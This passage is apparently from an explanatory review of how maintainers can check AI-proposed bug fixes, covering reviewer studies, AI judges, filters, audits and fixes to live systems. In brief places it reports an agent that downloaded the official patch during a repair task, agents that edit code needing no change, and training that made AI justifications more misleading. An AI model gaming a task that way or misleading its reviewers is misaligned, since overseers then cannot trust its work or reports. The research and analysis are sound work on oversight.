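The tools of the time fell far short of these wishes. Noller and colleagues ran five of them on 60 bugs, allowing an hour per bug, and looked only at the top ten patches. The best tool found a correct patch for eight bugs, and it had been given the line to change.

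Tests were the most popular form of evidence. Some 93% of developers said that additional test cases would increase their trust in a patch, compared with 70% for logical constraints, 68% for assertions in the code and 59% for answering the tool's questions. To validate a finished patch, 85% wanted to know where the tool had located the fault and the fix, and 79% wanted the tests it had generated. Only ten people asked for a summary of the cause and the repair. But the survey listed tests as an option, while respondents had to think of summaries themselves, so this doesn't show that developers cared less about summaries.

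A current agent typically delivers one patch and summarizes it without being asked, so the five-patch limit and the waiting times are mostly of historical interest. The preference for tests is still relevant, but it reflects what makes reviewers trust a patch. Extra tests that all miss the same case would make a reviewer more confident in a wrong patch.

### How people chose between two security patches

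Researchers who build repair tools have rarely studied the people who use them. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, cite a count in which fewer than 7% of 260 automated repair studies up to 2018 involved human participants. For their own experiment, they recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals. After they removed people who withheld consent or failed attention checks, 93 remained.

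Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities in Java projects and chose between two patches for each, for a total of 372 choices. GPT-4o wrote one patch in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other, but the participants didn't know this. One vulnerability was of the same type as the flaw in plexus-utils, where the check treats a folder and a neighbour with a longer name as the same folder.

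Before choosing, participants rated both patches from 1 to 5 on six statements. Four of the ratings predicted the choice.

| Statement about the patch | Odds ratio | Chance of choosing a patch rated one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| It preserves the existing functionality | 2.6 | 73% |
| I understand how it removes the vulnerability | 2.5 | 72% |
| It removes the vulnerability | 2.1 | 67% |
| I can apply it without further changes | 1.9 | 65% |

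An odds ratio of 2.6 means that one extra point multiplies the odds of choosing the patch by 2.6. The last column converts this into a percentage for someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing it. The other two statements, about understanding the patch's intention and its overall effect on the code's behaviour, did not improve the prediction beyond the first four.

About 45% of the participants' written reasons mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the code was to understand. Only 7% mentioned preserving functionality, even though it had the highest odds ratio, perhaps because people take it for granted until a patch seems to break something. Participants liked readable code, but readability rarely decided their choice. For example, one participant found a patch easier to understand but chose the other because it checked the file name properly.

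None of the six ratings significantly predicted the 14 professionals' choices, but they made only 56 choices, which is too few to conclude much. The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their answers, compared with 49% for the students, and good coding practice in 14%, compared with 3%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals relied on the earlier testing, since everyone knew that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests.

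These results describe preferences, not accuracy. The researchers had checked by hand that every patch fixed the vulnerability without changing the intended behaviour, so participants had no wrong patches to catch. The researchers advise toolmakers, among other things, to add comments that explain how a patch prevents the vulnerability, and 82% of participants said that comments had influenced their decisions. A tool that follows this advice will probably get more of its patches accepted, but these may include wrong patches with good comments.

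### Does it matter who wrote the patch?

After each choice between two patches, the experimenters falsely told participants that a human had written one and an AI the other, then let them change their minds. When told that an AI had written the patch they chose, 17.2% switched to the other one, compared with 6.5% when told that a human had written it.

Some people may have switched because they looked at the code again, but that should have happened about equally often in both cases, so the difference of nearly 11 percentage points is good evidence of a bias against AI-written code. The difference came entirely from the students. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, but a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed in so few cases. Most of the explanations people gave for their final choice (73%) did not comment on who had written the patch.

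Labelling code as AI-written may also change how long people look at it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, used code that humans had written before October 2021, with faults planted in it, and labelled selected sections as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a given section with the label and others saw it without. Participants spent more time on labelled sections but did not scrutinize them more closely. If this holds in real projects, telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code makes reviews longer without making them more careful.

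### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

The clearest evidence that explanations can mislead comes from fact-checking, not code review. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw Wikipedia passages, a GPT-3.5 explanation, or both. Another group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

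| What people saw | Correct judgements when the AI's explanation was right | Correct judgements when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The AI's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and the AI's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Each row splits the claims by whether the single AI explanation reached the right answer, even for people who didn't see it. On average, people did about as well with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But compared with the passages, the explanation made people 8 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. People spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so the errors don't seem to have made them suspicious.

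For a maintainer, one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. In the invented break-even example, accepting a wrong fix does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. With that ratio, and if the rates from fact-checking applied to patches, explanations would have to be right more than 95% of the time to do better than the passages, ignoring the time explanations save. If both mistakes did equal harm, 70% would be enough.

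Asking the AI to argue both sides reduced the harm but also removed the benefit, because people had to work out which argument was better. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't reliably help either. People took 2.7 minutes per claim and still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Current models give wrong answers less often, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through several stages of training, using mathematics and factual questions. The models became much more accurate, but their justifications did not become more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one case, training on preferences between answers made the justifications more misleading. Among the wrong answers that raters had missed without a justification, the share they caught with one fell from 72% to 60%. The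 raters were language models, so the result may not apply to people.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a small test in which 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without. They were right 80.9% of the time with a justification and 83.6% without one, a difference of about four judgements out of 152 that could easily be chance. The justifications brought no visible benefit, perhaps because the students could already solve most of the problems.

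### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people decide whether to check an AI system's answer by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. This would explain why so many explanations fail to reduce overreliance, since reading them takes about as much effort as solving the problem.

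Five experiments with 731 people tested the idea using mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, seeing the route drawn made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 rows by 50 columns), people who saw the drawn route accepted fewer wrong exits. Giving the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help at any size. The list contained all the information in the drawing, but people had to trace it through the maze step by step.

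Making the mistake more obvious helped further. When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The results support Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify an answer. They also suggest that explanations are most useful for patches that would otherwise take a long time to understand. Reading a three-paragraph explanation of a one-line change to a familiar function may take longer than reading the code.

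But explanations are unusually helpful for mazes. The route to a wrong exit always contained a visible error, whereas every sentence in a description of a wrong patch can be true, as with the `index < 3` patch.

### Showing what a patch does when it runs

An alternative is to show reviewers the values that a program computes with and without a patch. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, built a tool called iFix that does this. One of their examples is a Java function that compares two samples and returns a p-value, which is a probability and so can't be greater than 1. The function fails on two samples of 1,500 numbers each. The faulty line and two of the patches that pass all the tests are, in simplified form:

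```
faulty    int     n1n2prod = n1 * n2;
correct   double  n1n2prod = n1 * n2;
wrong     int     n1n2prod = n1 * 2 * 2;
```

Both `n1` and `n2` are 1,500. The function later multiplies `n1n2prod` by 3,001, which gives about 6.8 billion. An `int` in Java can hold only about 2.1 billion, so the result wraps round to a negative number. The function then divides it by 12 to get a variance and tries to take the square root, which doesn't exist for a negative number. Working through the code gives these values:

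| Value | Faulty code | Correct patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n1n2prod` | 2,250,000 | 2,250,000 | 6,000 |
| Variance | negative | 562,687,500 | 1,500,500 |
| Returned p-value | not a number | between 0.1 and 1 | 2 |

The wrong patch returns a probability of 2, but it passes because the test only requires a result above 0.1. A reviewer who sees the table can reject the patch without knowing the statistical method. With only the code, the reviewer has to notice that `2 * 2` makes no sense there, and other wrong patches in the list look more reasonable.

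Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested iFix with 28 programmers (20 students and 8 professionals). For each of four real bugs, an older repair tool had produced between 7 and 33 patches that passed the tests. Each participant worked on three of the bugs: one with iFix, one by hand, and one with InPaFer, a tool that narrows down the patches using the programmer's answers to questions about what the program should do. They had 20 minutes per bug and could run the code, use a debugger or search online with all three methods.

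| Method | People who chose a correct patch | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| iFix | 28 of 28 | 7.5 minutes |
| InPaFer | 26 of 28 | 11.1 minutes |
| By hand | 20 of 28 | 11.75 minutes |

People who worked by hand could have looked up the same values in the debugger, but 19 of the 28 read the code line by line instead. With iFix, 27 never opened the debugger because iFix already showed them the values. This fits the maze experiments, in which people used information when doing so took little effort.

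The experiment measures both time and correctness on real patches, which makes it more relevant to maintainers than the work on mazes and Wikipedia claims. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the values, because iFix also groups similar patches so that people have fewer to read. The participants' task was also easier in one respect than a maintainer's, because they knew they were looking for a correct patch in a list. A maintainer with a single proposal has to consider that it may be wrong and that there is no better one to choose.

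An incorrect patch takes time to read and may also send the reviewer in the wrong direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Eladawy and colleagues in which people who received a plausible but incorrect patch were 65% less successful at fixing the bug than people who debugged it without any patch.

### When more detail slows the review

Reviewers spend some time looking at everything a proposal displays, even the parts they don't need. Two randomised trials at Meta measured this in daily work. Reviewers there comment on a colleague's code, an AI system drafts patches that make the requested changes, and the colleague decides whether to use them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews with and without these patches.

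In the first trial, in October and November 2024, reviewers could also see the AI's patches. Code changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent about 6% more time looking at them. (The paper gives both 5.5% and 6.7% for the second figure.) Reviewers were checking the AI's patches even though the decision was someone else's. Reviews took longer the more patches the page displayed, even when reviewers neither accepted nor rejected any.

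The team then collapsed the patches for reviewers and left them visible to the people who wrote the code. In a second trial, the increases were 0.4% and 1.2%, too small to distinguish from chance. Hiding the patches seems to have solved the problem, but the trials measured only time and would not have detected a rise in false acceptances. The new design would have caused one if the reviewers' extra attention had been stopping bad patches.

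A large patch creates a similar problem. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study of how developers would like to review AI-written changes, points out that these changes tend to be larger and touch more files than human ones. They also present every part with the same confidence. So a reviewer of a twelve-file patch can't tell which file contains the risky decision and which contain routine renaming, and may give them all equal attention.

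More text helps reviewers only if it directs their attention. A sentence naming the one condition the author was unsure about takes a few seconds to read, so it is worth including even if it prevents very little trouble.

### A summary, an agent log or a runnable test?

A fix proposal can include a short summary of the root cause, a full log of the agent's actions, or a test the reviewer can run, and these serve different purposes.

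A reviewer can read a summary quickly and learn what the author believes, which can expose a misdiagnosis, especially if the reviewer knows the code well. A useful summary is specific enough to be proved wrong. "Fixed a type confusion in `range()`" describes both the correct patch and the defensive one, while "The function now rejects a number paired with a string" describes only the defensive patch, and a PHP developer would probably object to it immediately. The summary still can't show that the patch works, and the fact-checking results suggest that a fluent one may make the reviewer less careful.

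An agent log records every file the agent opened, every command it ran and every result. It contains far more evidence than a summary, but the reader has to reconstruct the route from it, as with the written directions through the maze. This comparison is a guess, because none of the experiments described here tested logs on reviewers. A log is probably more useful for answering a specific question than for reading from start to finish. For example, Le and colleagues found that an agent had downloaded the official patch within its first four actions, which no summary of the bug would have revealed. A maintainer can search a log for the test command to see whether the agent ever ran it, and ignore the rest.

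A runnable test gives a result that doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a system that generates such tests to explain bugs. Each test states a general property the program should have and checks it on many inputs. In an evaluation on AI-written patches for 396 issues in Python projects, the tests rejected 105 of the 245 incorrect patches and 19 of the 151 correct ones. No human reviewers took part.

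About 85% of the patches that failed their generated tests were wrong. Only 49% of those that passed were correct, compared with 38% of all patches before testing. A failure is therefore strong evidence that a patch is wrong, but reviewers still have to do most of the checking when a patch passes. Of the 19 correct patches that failed, 15 failed because the generated test was wrong.

AI reviewers can also explain the faults they find and propose fixes that developers can test. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) asked language models to judge programs, some with planted faults. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs. When they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8%, so the extra work hardly changed their decisions. But nearly every correct rejection now came with an explanation that other models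 judged to have identified the planted fault, and with an edit that a developer could run against the tests.

The models also rejected 16% of the correct programs. If 10 of every 100 submissions were faulty, a developer would receive about 10 justified rejections and 14 unjustified ones, each with an explanation and a suggested fix. The explanations might help the developer dismiss the false alarms quickly, or lead them to change correct code. The paper proposes a timed study to compare the time saved on real faults with the time lost on false alarms.

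## Which proposals should be filtered out before a person sees them?

A project should first reject proposals that don't build, fail the tests or repair a bug that somebody has already fixed, because a computer can detect these easily. It can then have a language model reject fixes that are probably wrong. This saves reviewing time, but the model also rejects good fixes and lets many bad ones through, so a person has to keep checking a sample of what it rejects. A repair system can also abstain when success is unlikely, either by not attempting a repair or by not showing it.

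### Predicting success before and after a repair

In *Abstain and Validate* (2026), Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues describe a filter for an AI agent that repairs bugs in Google's own code. It works in five steps:

1. A small model reads the bug's title and description, without any code, and predicts whether the agent will succeed. It answers "success" or "failure", and the probability it gives to "success" serves as a score. If the score is below 0.5, the agent skips the bug.
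2. The agent attempts the remaining bugs, with up to 25 steps per attempt.
3. The build system compiles each patch and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. It drops patches that fail, and also those for which the agent's own last test run failed.
4. A model reads the bug report and the original versions of the files that the patch changes, then writes criteria for a correct fix. It sees neither the patch nor the developers' fix.
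5. The model then judges the patch and its test results against these criteria. It decides whether the patch fixes the bug, explains why, and produces a confidence score.

The researchers tested the filter on 174 bugs that people had reported and developers had since fixed. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeded if it passed a hidden reproduction test. The table's last three columns apply the break-even rule with an invented writing time of 60 minutes, one fix shown per bug and no false acceptances. Under these assumptions, the longest worthwhile review is the success rate times 60 minutes.

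| Filter | Bugs shown | Success rate | Longest review that pays | Total saved if a review takes 5 min | Total saved if a review takes 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 0.11 | 6.6 min | 278 min | −1,462 min |
| Prediction only | 39 | 0.21 | 12.6 min | 296 min | −94 min |
| Prediction, then the judge's yes or no | 33 | 0.29 | 17.4 min | 409 min | 79 min |
| Prediction, then the top 25% of scores | 25 | 0.35 | 21 min | 400 min | 150 min |
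| Prediction, then the top 10% of scores | 12 | 0.53 | 31.8 min | 322 min | 202 min |

With the strictest setting, a review can take nearly five times as long and still save time overall. That setting saves the most time when a review takes 15 minutes, but when a review takes 5 minutes, using the judge's plain yes or no saves more in total because more good fixes reach the reviewer.

False acceptances strengthen the case for filtering. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the reviewer misses one wrong fix in fifty and each miss loses 600 minutes. The unfiltered proposals then aren't worth reviewing. Under the strictest setting, the expected loss from these misses is 0.47 × 0.02 × (600 − 60) = 5.1 minutes, so a review is still worthwhile if it takes up to 26.7 minutes.

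The 0.53 is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 bugs, and the true rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The experiment also used two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash for the predictions and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the repairs and judgements. Current agents presumably succeed more often than one time in nine, so a filter has less room to raise the success rate.

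The prediction step filters out many bugs that the agent could have fixed. The agent succeeded at least once on about 47 of the 174 bugs, and the published rates imply that the prediction step kept only about 17 of those. The step tended to keep bugs with longer reports (1,239 characters on average, compared with 772) and with more names from the code. A short report can describe a serious bug, so a project that skips one should ask the reporter for details or pass the report to a person.

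### Bugs that machines report

Google's monitoring tools also report bugs automatically. These reports always include precise evidence, such as a failing test or a trace of the function calls that led to the crash, so the researchers skipped the prediction step and tested only the judge.

One set contained 198 null pointer errors, which occur when a program follows a reference that points to nothing. People accepted 38% of the patches that had passed the build and the regression tests. Showing them only the patches with the top 10% of confidence scores raised the acceptance rate to 62%, which increases the longest worthwhile review from 22.8 to 37.2 minutes. Filtering by the judge's yes-or-no verdict made little difference.

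The other set contained 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for memory errors and similar faults. Half of the patches that passed the reproduction test were acceptable, and the strictest filter raised that share to 62%. The share reached 65% when the judge read the agent's full log instead of the written criteria, but this difference means little with so few bugs.

A reviewer could do better still on these bugs by looking at more patches. Without the judge, a set of four patches that passed the reproduction test included at least one acceptable patch 74% of the time. The judge didn't help with data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once. Cambronero and colleagues suspect it accepted patches that stopped the race but made the program hold a lock for too long.

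### Where should the judge's criteria come from?

A judge with wrong criteria will accept a wrong patch. In one Google bug report, somebody asked for amounts without decimal places when a customer chose to spend points. The developers added an option for that case, but the agent changed one constant from true to false, which altered the format everywhere the program called the function. The judge's criteria, written by a model, named the right function but didn't limit the change to customers spending points, so the judge accepted the patch.

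Even so, written criteria helped with the human-reported bugs. A judge with criteria caught 58% of the bad patches, compared with 7% for a judge that read only the bug report and the agent's log.

A person can correct the criteria before the judge uses them. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also from Google, tests this. For each bug, a model drafts a rubric that gives the root cause, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. One developer edits the draft and another confirms the edits. The model can then apply the rubric to any number of patches for that bug.

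The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements. Some of the deleted requirements called for unnecessary changes, and others would have ruled out any patch that differed from the developers' own fix.

Shi and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 115 patches for 48 sanitizer bugs. Every patch passed its reproduction test, but three people rated the patches with the same rubrics, discussed their disagreements, and considered only 44 valid. The table compares the model's verdicts with theirs. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

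| Measure | 81 patches on which the raters agreed at once | All 115 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Precision (share of accepted patches that were valid) | 80% | 65% |
| Recall (share of valid patches that the judge accepted) | 94% | 93% |
| Share of rejected patches that were invalid | 95% | 94% |

On the full set, the judge removed 49 of the 71 invalid patches and only 3 of the 44 valid ones. The human edits were worthwhile, because with the unedited drafts the judge would have removed about 15 valid patches.

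The raters and the model may have agreed partly because they used the same rubrics. If a rubric was wrong, both could have reached the same wrong verdict. The model also drafted each rubric from the developers' fix, which doesn't exist yet for a new bug. The method therefore suits a company that compares repair systems on old bugs. A maintainer could write a rubric from the diagnosis instead, but for a single patch, checking a 2,000-character rubric may take as long as checking the patch.

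Old reviews are another source of criteria. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, a system built for the part of Linux that manages memory. A model condensed reviewers' advice from 177 email discussions in 2024 into 1,029 rules. When a new patch arrives, FLINT retrieves the relevant rules and source code and lists possible problems. It then drops any problem that a later patch in the same series solves.

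Each FLINT report cites the rules it used and the emails they came from, so a maintainer can check the basis of a complaint. In one case, FLINT found that a task could move to another processor just before taking a lock, and would then take the wrong lock. The related rule was to check conditions immediately before acting on them.

In a sample of 20 reports, 7 were false. Without the rules and the retrieved code, the same model produced 11 false reports out of 20, but that difference could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues counted a report as true only if developers had fixed or discussed the problem, so some reports counted as false may describe real problems. The rules helped most with locking but made FLINT worse at finding buffer overflows, probably because the old discussions were mainly about parts of the program running at the same time.

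FLINT gives advice and doesn't block patches, which seems right because about a third of its reports are false. The advice could still be useful, because 53% of patches in a 2024 sample from the same part of Linux received no review.

### What Meta checks before asking for a review

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs failing tests at Meta. A patch reaches a reviewer only if the failing test now passes, a model judge finds the patch acceptable, and Meta's servers can build the affected code and run its tests. The reviewer receives these results, the original task, and a link to the log of the agent's actions.

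From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 and merged 405, which is 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed. If writing a fix would take an engineer 60 minutes and engineers accept no incorrect fixes, reviewing at this merge rate saves time only when reviews average less than 18.9 minutes.

The model judge probably contributed little to this result. Engineers had labelled 244 of the agent's patches, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. The judge removed 72 of the unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones, which raised the acceptable share from 23% to 29%. About 87% of its rejections were right, but 77% would have been right if it had rejected patches at random. (The paper's table of rates has the two classes swapped, so these figures come from its counts.)

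Simpler checks dealt with a more common complaint. Of 100 comments by engineers that the researchers examined, 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only some of the time. Meta now runs the test before the agent starts, to confirm that it fails reliably, and holds back the agent's patch if an engineer has already attached a change to the task.

Agents can't be relied on to notice that a bug is gone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents on issues that the developers' patch had already resolved. The agents made unwanted edits in 28% to 40% of cases when prompted with only the issue description. Telling them to reproduce the problem first, and to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, lowered this to 12% to 35%. A separate program that runs the reproduction test and stops the agent if the test passes would be more dependable.

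Filtering by correctness alone can remove useful patches. Of the 100 comments, 19 described partly correct patches as useful, and some engineers used these patches to find the fault and then wrote a better fix.

### How many good fixes does a filter lose?

A strict filter can discard most of the patches that pass the hidden test. For Google's human-reported bugs, such patches had an average 54% chance of getting past the judge when it gave a yes or no verdict, 36% when only the top quarter of scores passed, and 16% when only the top tenth did.

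Newer AI judges reject fewer good fixes but still accept many bad ones. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python framework for websites, in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* All the patches passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could run code and write their own tests. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, for about 9 cents per review. Across all three models and three effort levels, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones.

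These error rates may be too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the stricter test may demand more than the issue asked for. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers, though their results reflect poorly on AI reviewers. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, report an even worse result from Amazon, where coding agents were right only 53% of the time when asked whether finished work was correct.

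The share of rejected patches that are correct depends heavily on the quality of the incoming patches. Suppose 1,000 patches arrive and 167 are wrong, which matches the share that Shen and colleagues calculated for Django. At the rates for Opus 5.5, the judge would reject 88 wrong patches and 48 correct ones, so 35% of the rejected patches would be correct. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, that share would fall to about 10%. A project that switches to a better repair agent and keeps the same judge may therefore find that a larger share of its rejections are mistakes.

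### Errors that the writer and the judge share

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when the model writing a patch and the model judging it come from the same family, they tend to make the same mistakes because their training is similar. Suppose the judge normally misses 20% of wrong patches. If half of the wrong patches come from a misreading that the judge shares, the judge will miss all of that half and 20% of the rest, or 60% overall.

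A judge model from another company may share fewer of the proposer's errors, but the same text can still mislead it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, with an incorrect condition. Every model that reviewed the change approved the condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. The review agents spent only about 8% of their turns running code. A project can reduce this risk by hiding the proposer's explanation from the judge and requiring the judge to run a test before accepting a patch.

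Retries also weaken a filter. If a judge lets through 47% of wrong patches and a repair system submits five different wrong ones for the same bug, the chance that at least one passes is about 96%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Limiting the number of attempts helps, and the reviewer should know how many attempts came before the patch they are reviewing.

### Thresholds that drift

Confidence scores aren't measured success rates, and they can shift when the project updates the judge. If a new model generally gives higher scores, a fixed threshold of 0.9 could let nearly every patch through. Google's filter avoids this by ranking the patches and accepting a fixed percentage.

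But a filter that passes a fixed percentage of patches doesn't adjust to changes in their quality. If 200 patches arrive each week and the filter passes the top 10%, reviewers will see 20 of them, whether 100 of the 200 are correct or only 5. Ranking is also of little use to a project that receives three proposals a month.

A project can watch for both problems by keeping a set of old patches with known verdicts and running the judge on them whenever the model, the prompt or the repair agent changes. It should also track what share of the fixes shown to reviewers get merged. If that share falls, the filter may have become too lenient or the proposals may have got worse.

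### Auditing the rejected proposals

The merge rate doesn't measure how many good fixes the filter rejected before reviewers saw them. To find those fixes, a project has to record every rejection with its score and reason, then have people review a random sample. Meta logs the patches that its judge rejects, and its team checked random samples of the agent's patches by hand during the rollout. Mixing accepted patches into the sample of rejected ones keeps the people checking it from knowing which patches the filter rejected.

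Suppose a filter rejects 1,000 proposals and shows maintainers 200, of which 100 are correct. Auditors review 60 of the rejected proposals and find that 3, or 5%, are correct. This suggests the filter discarded about 50 correct fixes, a third of all the correct ones. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from about 17 to 137.

A filter may be set correctly even if it loses a third of the good fixes. If a fix takes 60 minutes to write, a group in which 5% of proposals are correct is worth reviewing only if each review takes less than 3 minutes. When 35% of the rejected patches are good, as in the Django calculation, the limit is 21 minutes. Those patches should go to the back of the review queue instead of being discarded.

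Some of the auditing can be automatic. When maintainers later fix a bug by hand, the project can run the developer's test on the patches that the filter rejected for that bug. Abstention is harder to audit because there is no patch to examine, so the project has to let the agent attempt a random sample of the bugs it would normally skip and see how many it fixes.

### Letting risk set the depth of review

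A filter can reject a proposal, send it for full review, or accept it without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review and sends riskier ones to people. A separate model first estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident, such as an outage. AI-written changes can normally skip human review only if they are among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if they come from a type of task with a good record.

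A type of task qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and has had few reversals and few human rejections. A model then reads the change, and a person must review it if the model finds any sign of risk. Approved changes wait for a set period in which somebody can still reject them, and daily limits keep a faulty task from adding too many changes to the code. For some changes that engineers write, RADAR allows a merge before human review.

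RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and the merged changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate. These results are encouraging, but RADAR picks changes that look safe, so they should cause less trouble even if its review does nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. RADAR also excludes changes to open source code, so its record doesn't show that an open source project could safely do the same.

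A maintainer can use risk to decide how long to review each fix, and still merge nothing automatically. Lijo's formula gives the best review time. If a fix has even odds of being correct, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, and writing a fix by hand takes 60 minutes, then the best review time when a wrong merge loses 100 minutes is 5 × ln(0.5 × (100 − 60) / 5), or about 7 minutes. It rises to 20 minutes for a loss of 600 minutes and to 32 minutes for a loss of 6,000. A small project has no incident history to train a risk model on, but its maintainers usually know which files read data from strangers and which only format error messages.

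## How can a fix that changes no code be checked?

Many software problems can be fixed without a patch, by changing a setting, restarting a service, going back to an earlier release, or telling a user which option to switch on. An engineer can check such a fix if the proposal includes the observation that justifies it, the exact command, the expected result, when to stop, and how to undo the change. AI systems now propose such fixes for large cloud services and carry out some of them, but much of the published evidence comes from test systems or from the companies that built the tools.

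### Why a live system is harder to check

A reviewer can run a patch on a copy of the program as often as necessary, from the same starting point each time. But an action on a live service changes the service while people are using it. Meanwhile, traffic rises and falls, queues fill up, and other engineers make their own changes. The fault may also go away by itself, which makes a useless action appear to have worked.

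The best way to check a patch is to remove it and see whether the crash returns. On a live service, that means breaking the service for customers again. Some actions can't be undone, such as deleting data without a backup or charging a customer's card.

The risk of a command can also depend on when it is run. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how Google uses AI to run its services, gives the example of taking a group of servers out of use. This normally carries little risk, but it can cause an outage when traffic in the region is at its peak.

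A project can turn some actions into patches. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) recommends submitting a configuration change as a pull request so that a reviewer can see the old and new values side by side. The reviewer still has to work out how the new value will affect the running service.

### A worked example

Suppose a web shop's order service runs on 20 servers and handles 2,000 orders a minute. At 14:00 an engineer deploys a configuration change that lowers the time limit for database requests from 5 seconds to 1, among other things. From 14:10, one order in five fails with a database timeout. An AI system concludes that the new limit is too short and proposes restoring the old one, starting with a single server. The commands are for Kubernetes, widely used software that runs services across many machines.

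| Part of the proposal | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | Orders fail with a database timeout, and the limit dropped from 5 seconds to 1 at 14:00 |
| Command | `kubectl set env deployment/orders-trial DB_TIMEOUT=5s` |
| Expected result | Fewer than 1% of orders on the trial server fail over the next 30 minutes |
| Stopping condition | More than 30% of orders on the trial server fail in any minute, or the expected result doesn't appear |
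| Way back | `kubectl rollout undo deployment/orders-trial` |

The diagnosis is wrong. The same configuration change also switched on a discount feature that opens database connections and never closes them. About ten minutes after a server starts, it has no connections left for discounts, and orders with a discount code, which are one in five, fail.

The observation in the table is true, so confirming it doesn't reveal the mistake. The time of the first failure is a better clue. A limit that is too short should have caused failures at 14:00, although a rise in traffic could explain the delay. The command also restarts the service on the trial server, which frees the connections, so the failures stop at once. They return within the full 30-minute wait, but an engineer who watched for only five minutes would miss this and restore the old limit on all 20 servers.

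A comparison exposes the mistake sooner. The engineer restarts the service on another server and leaves the limit at 1 second. Both servers recover, so the restart must have helped, and nothing suggests that the limit matters. Like reverting a patch, this tests whether the change fixed the fault, but it doesn't deliberately bring the fault back.

Undoing the whole configuration change would have ended the failures even though nobody knew the cause. In an outage this is often the best first step, provided the change is small and recent. Going back to an earlier release is riskier when AI tools help developers submit dozens of changes quickly, because it can remove security fixes made since then. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore favor switching off only the faulty feature.

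### Dry runs and small trials

In a dry run, the software checks a command and reports what it would do, without doing it. Adding `--dry-run=server` to the command in the table would catch a misspelt server group or a setting in the wrong format. It takes seconds and can't harm customers. In the example, the dry run succeeds because the command is valid and only the reason for running it is wrong.

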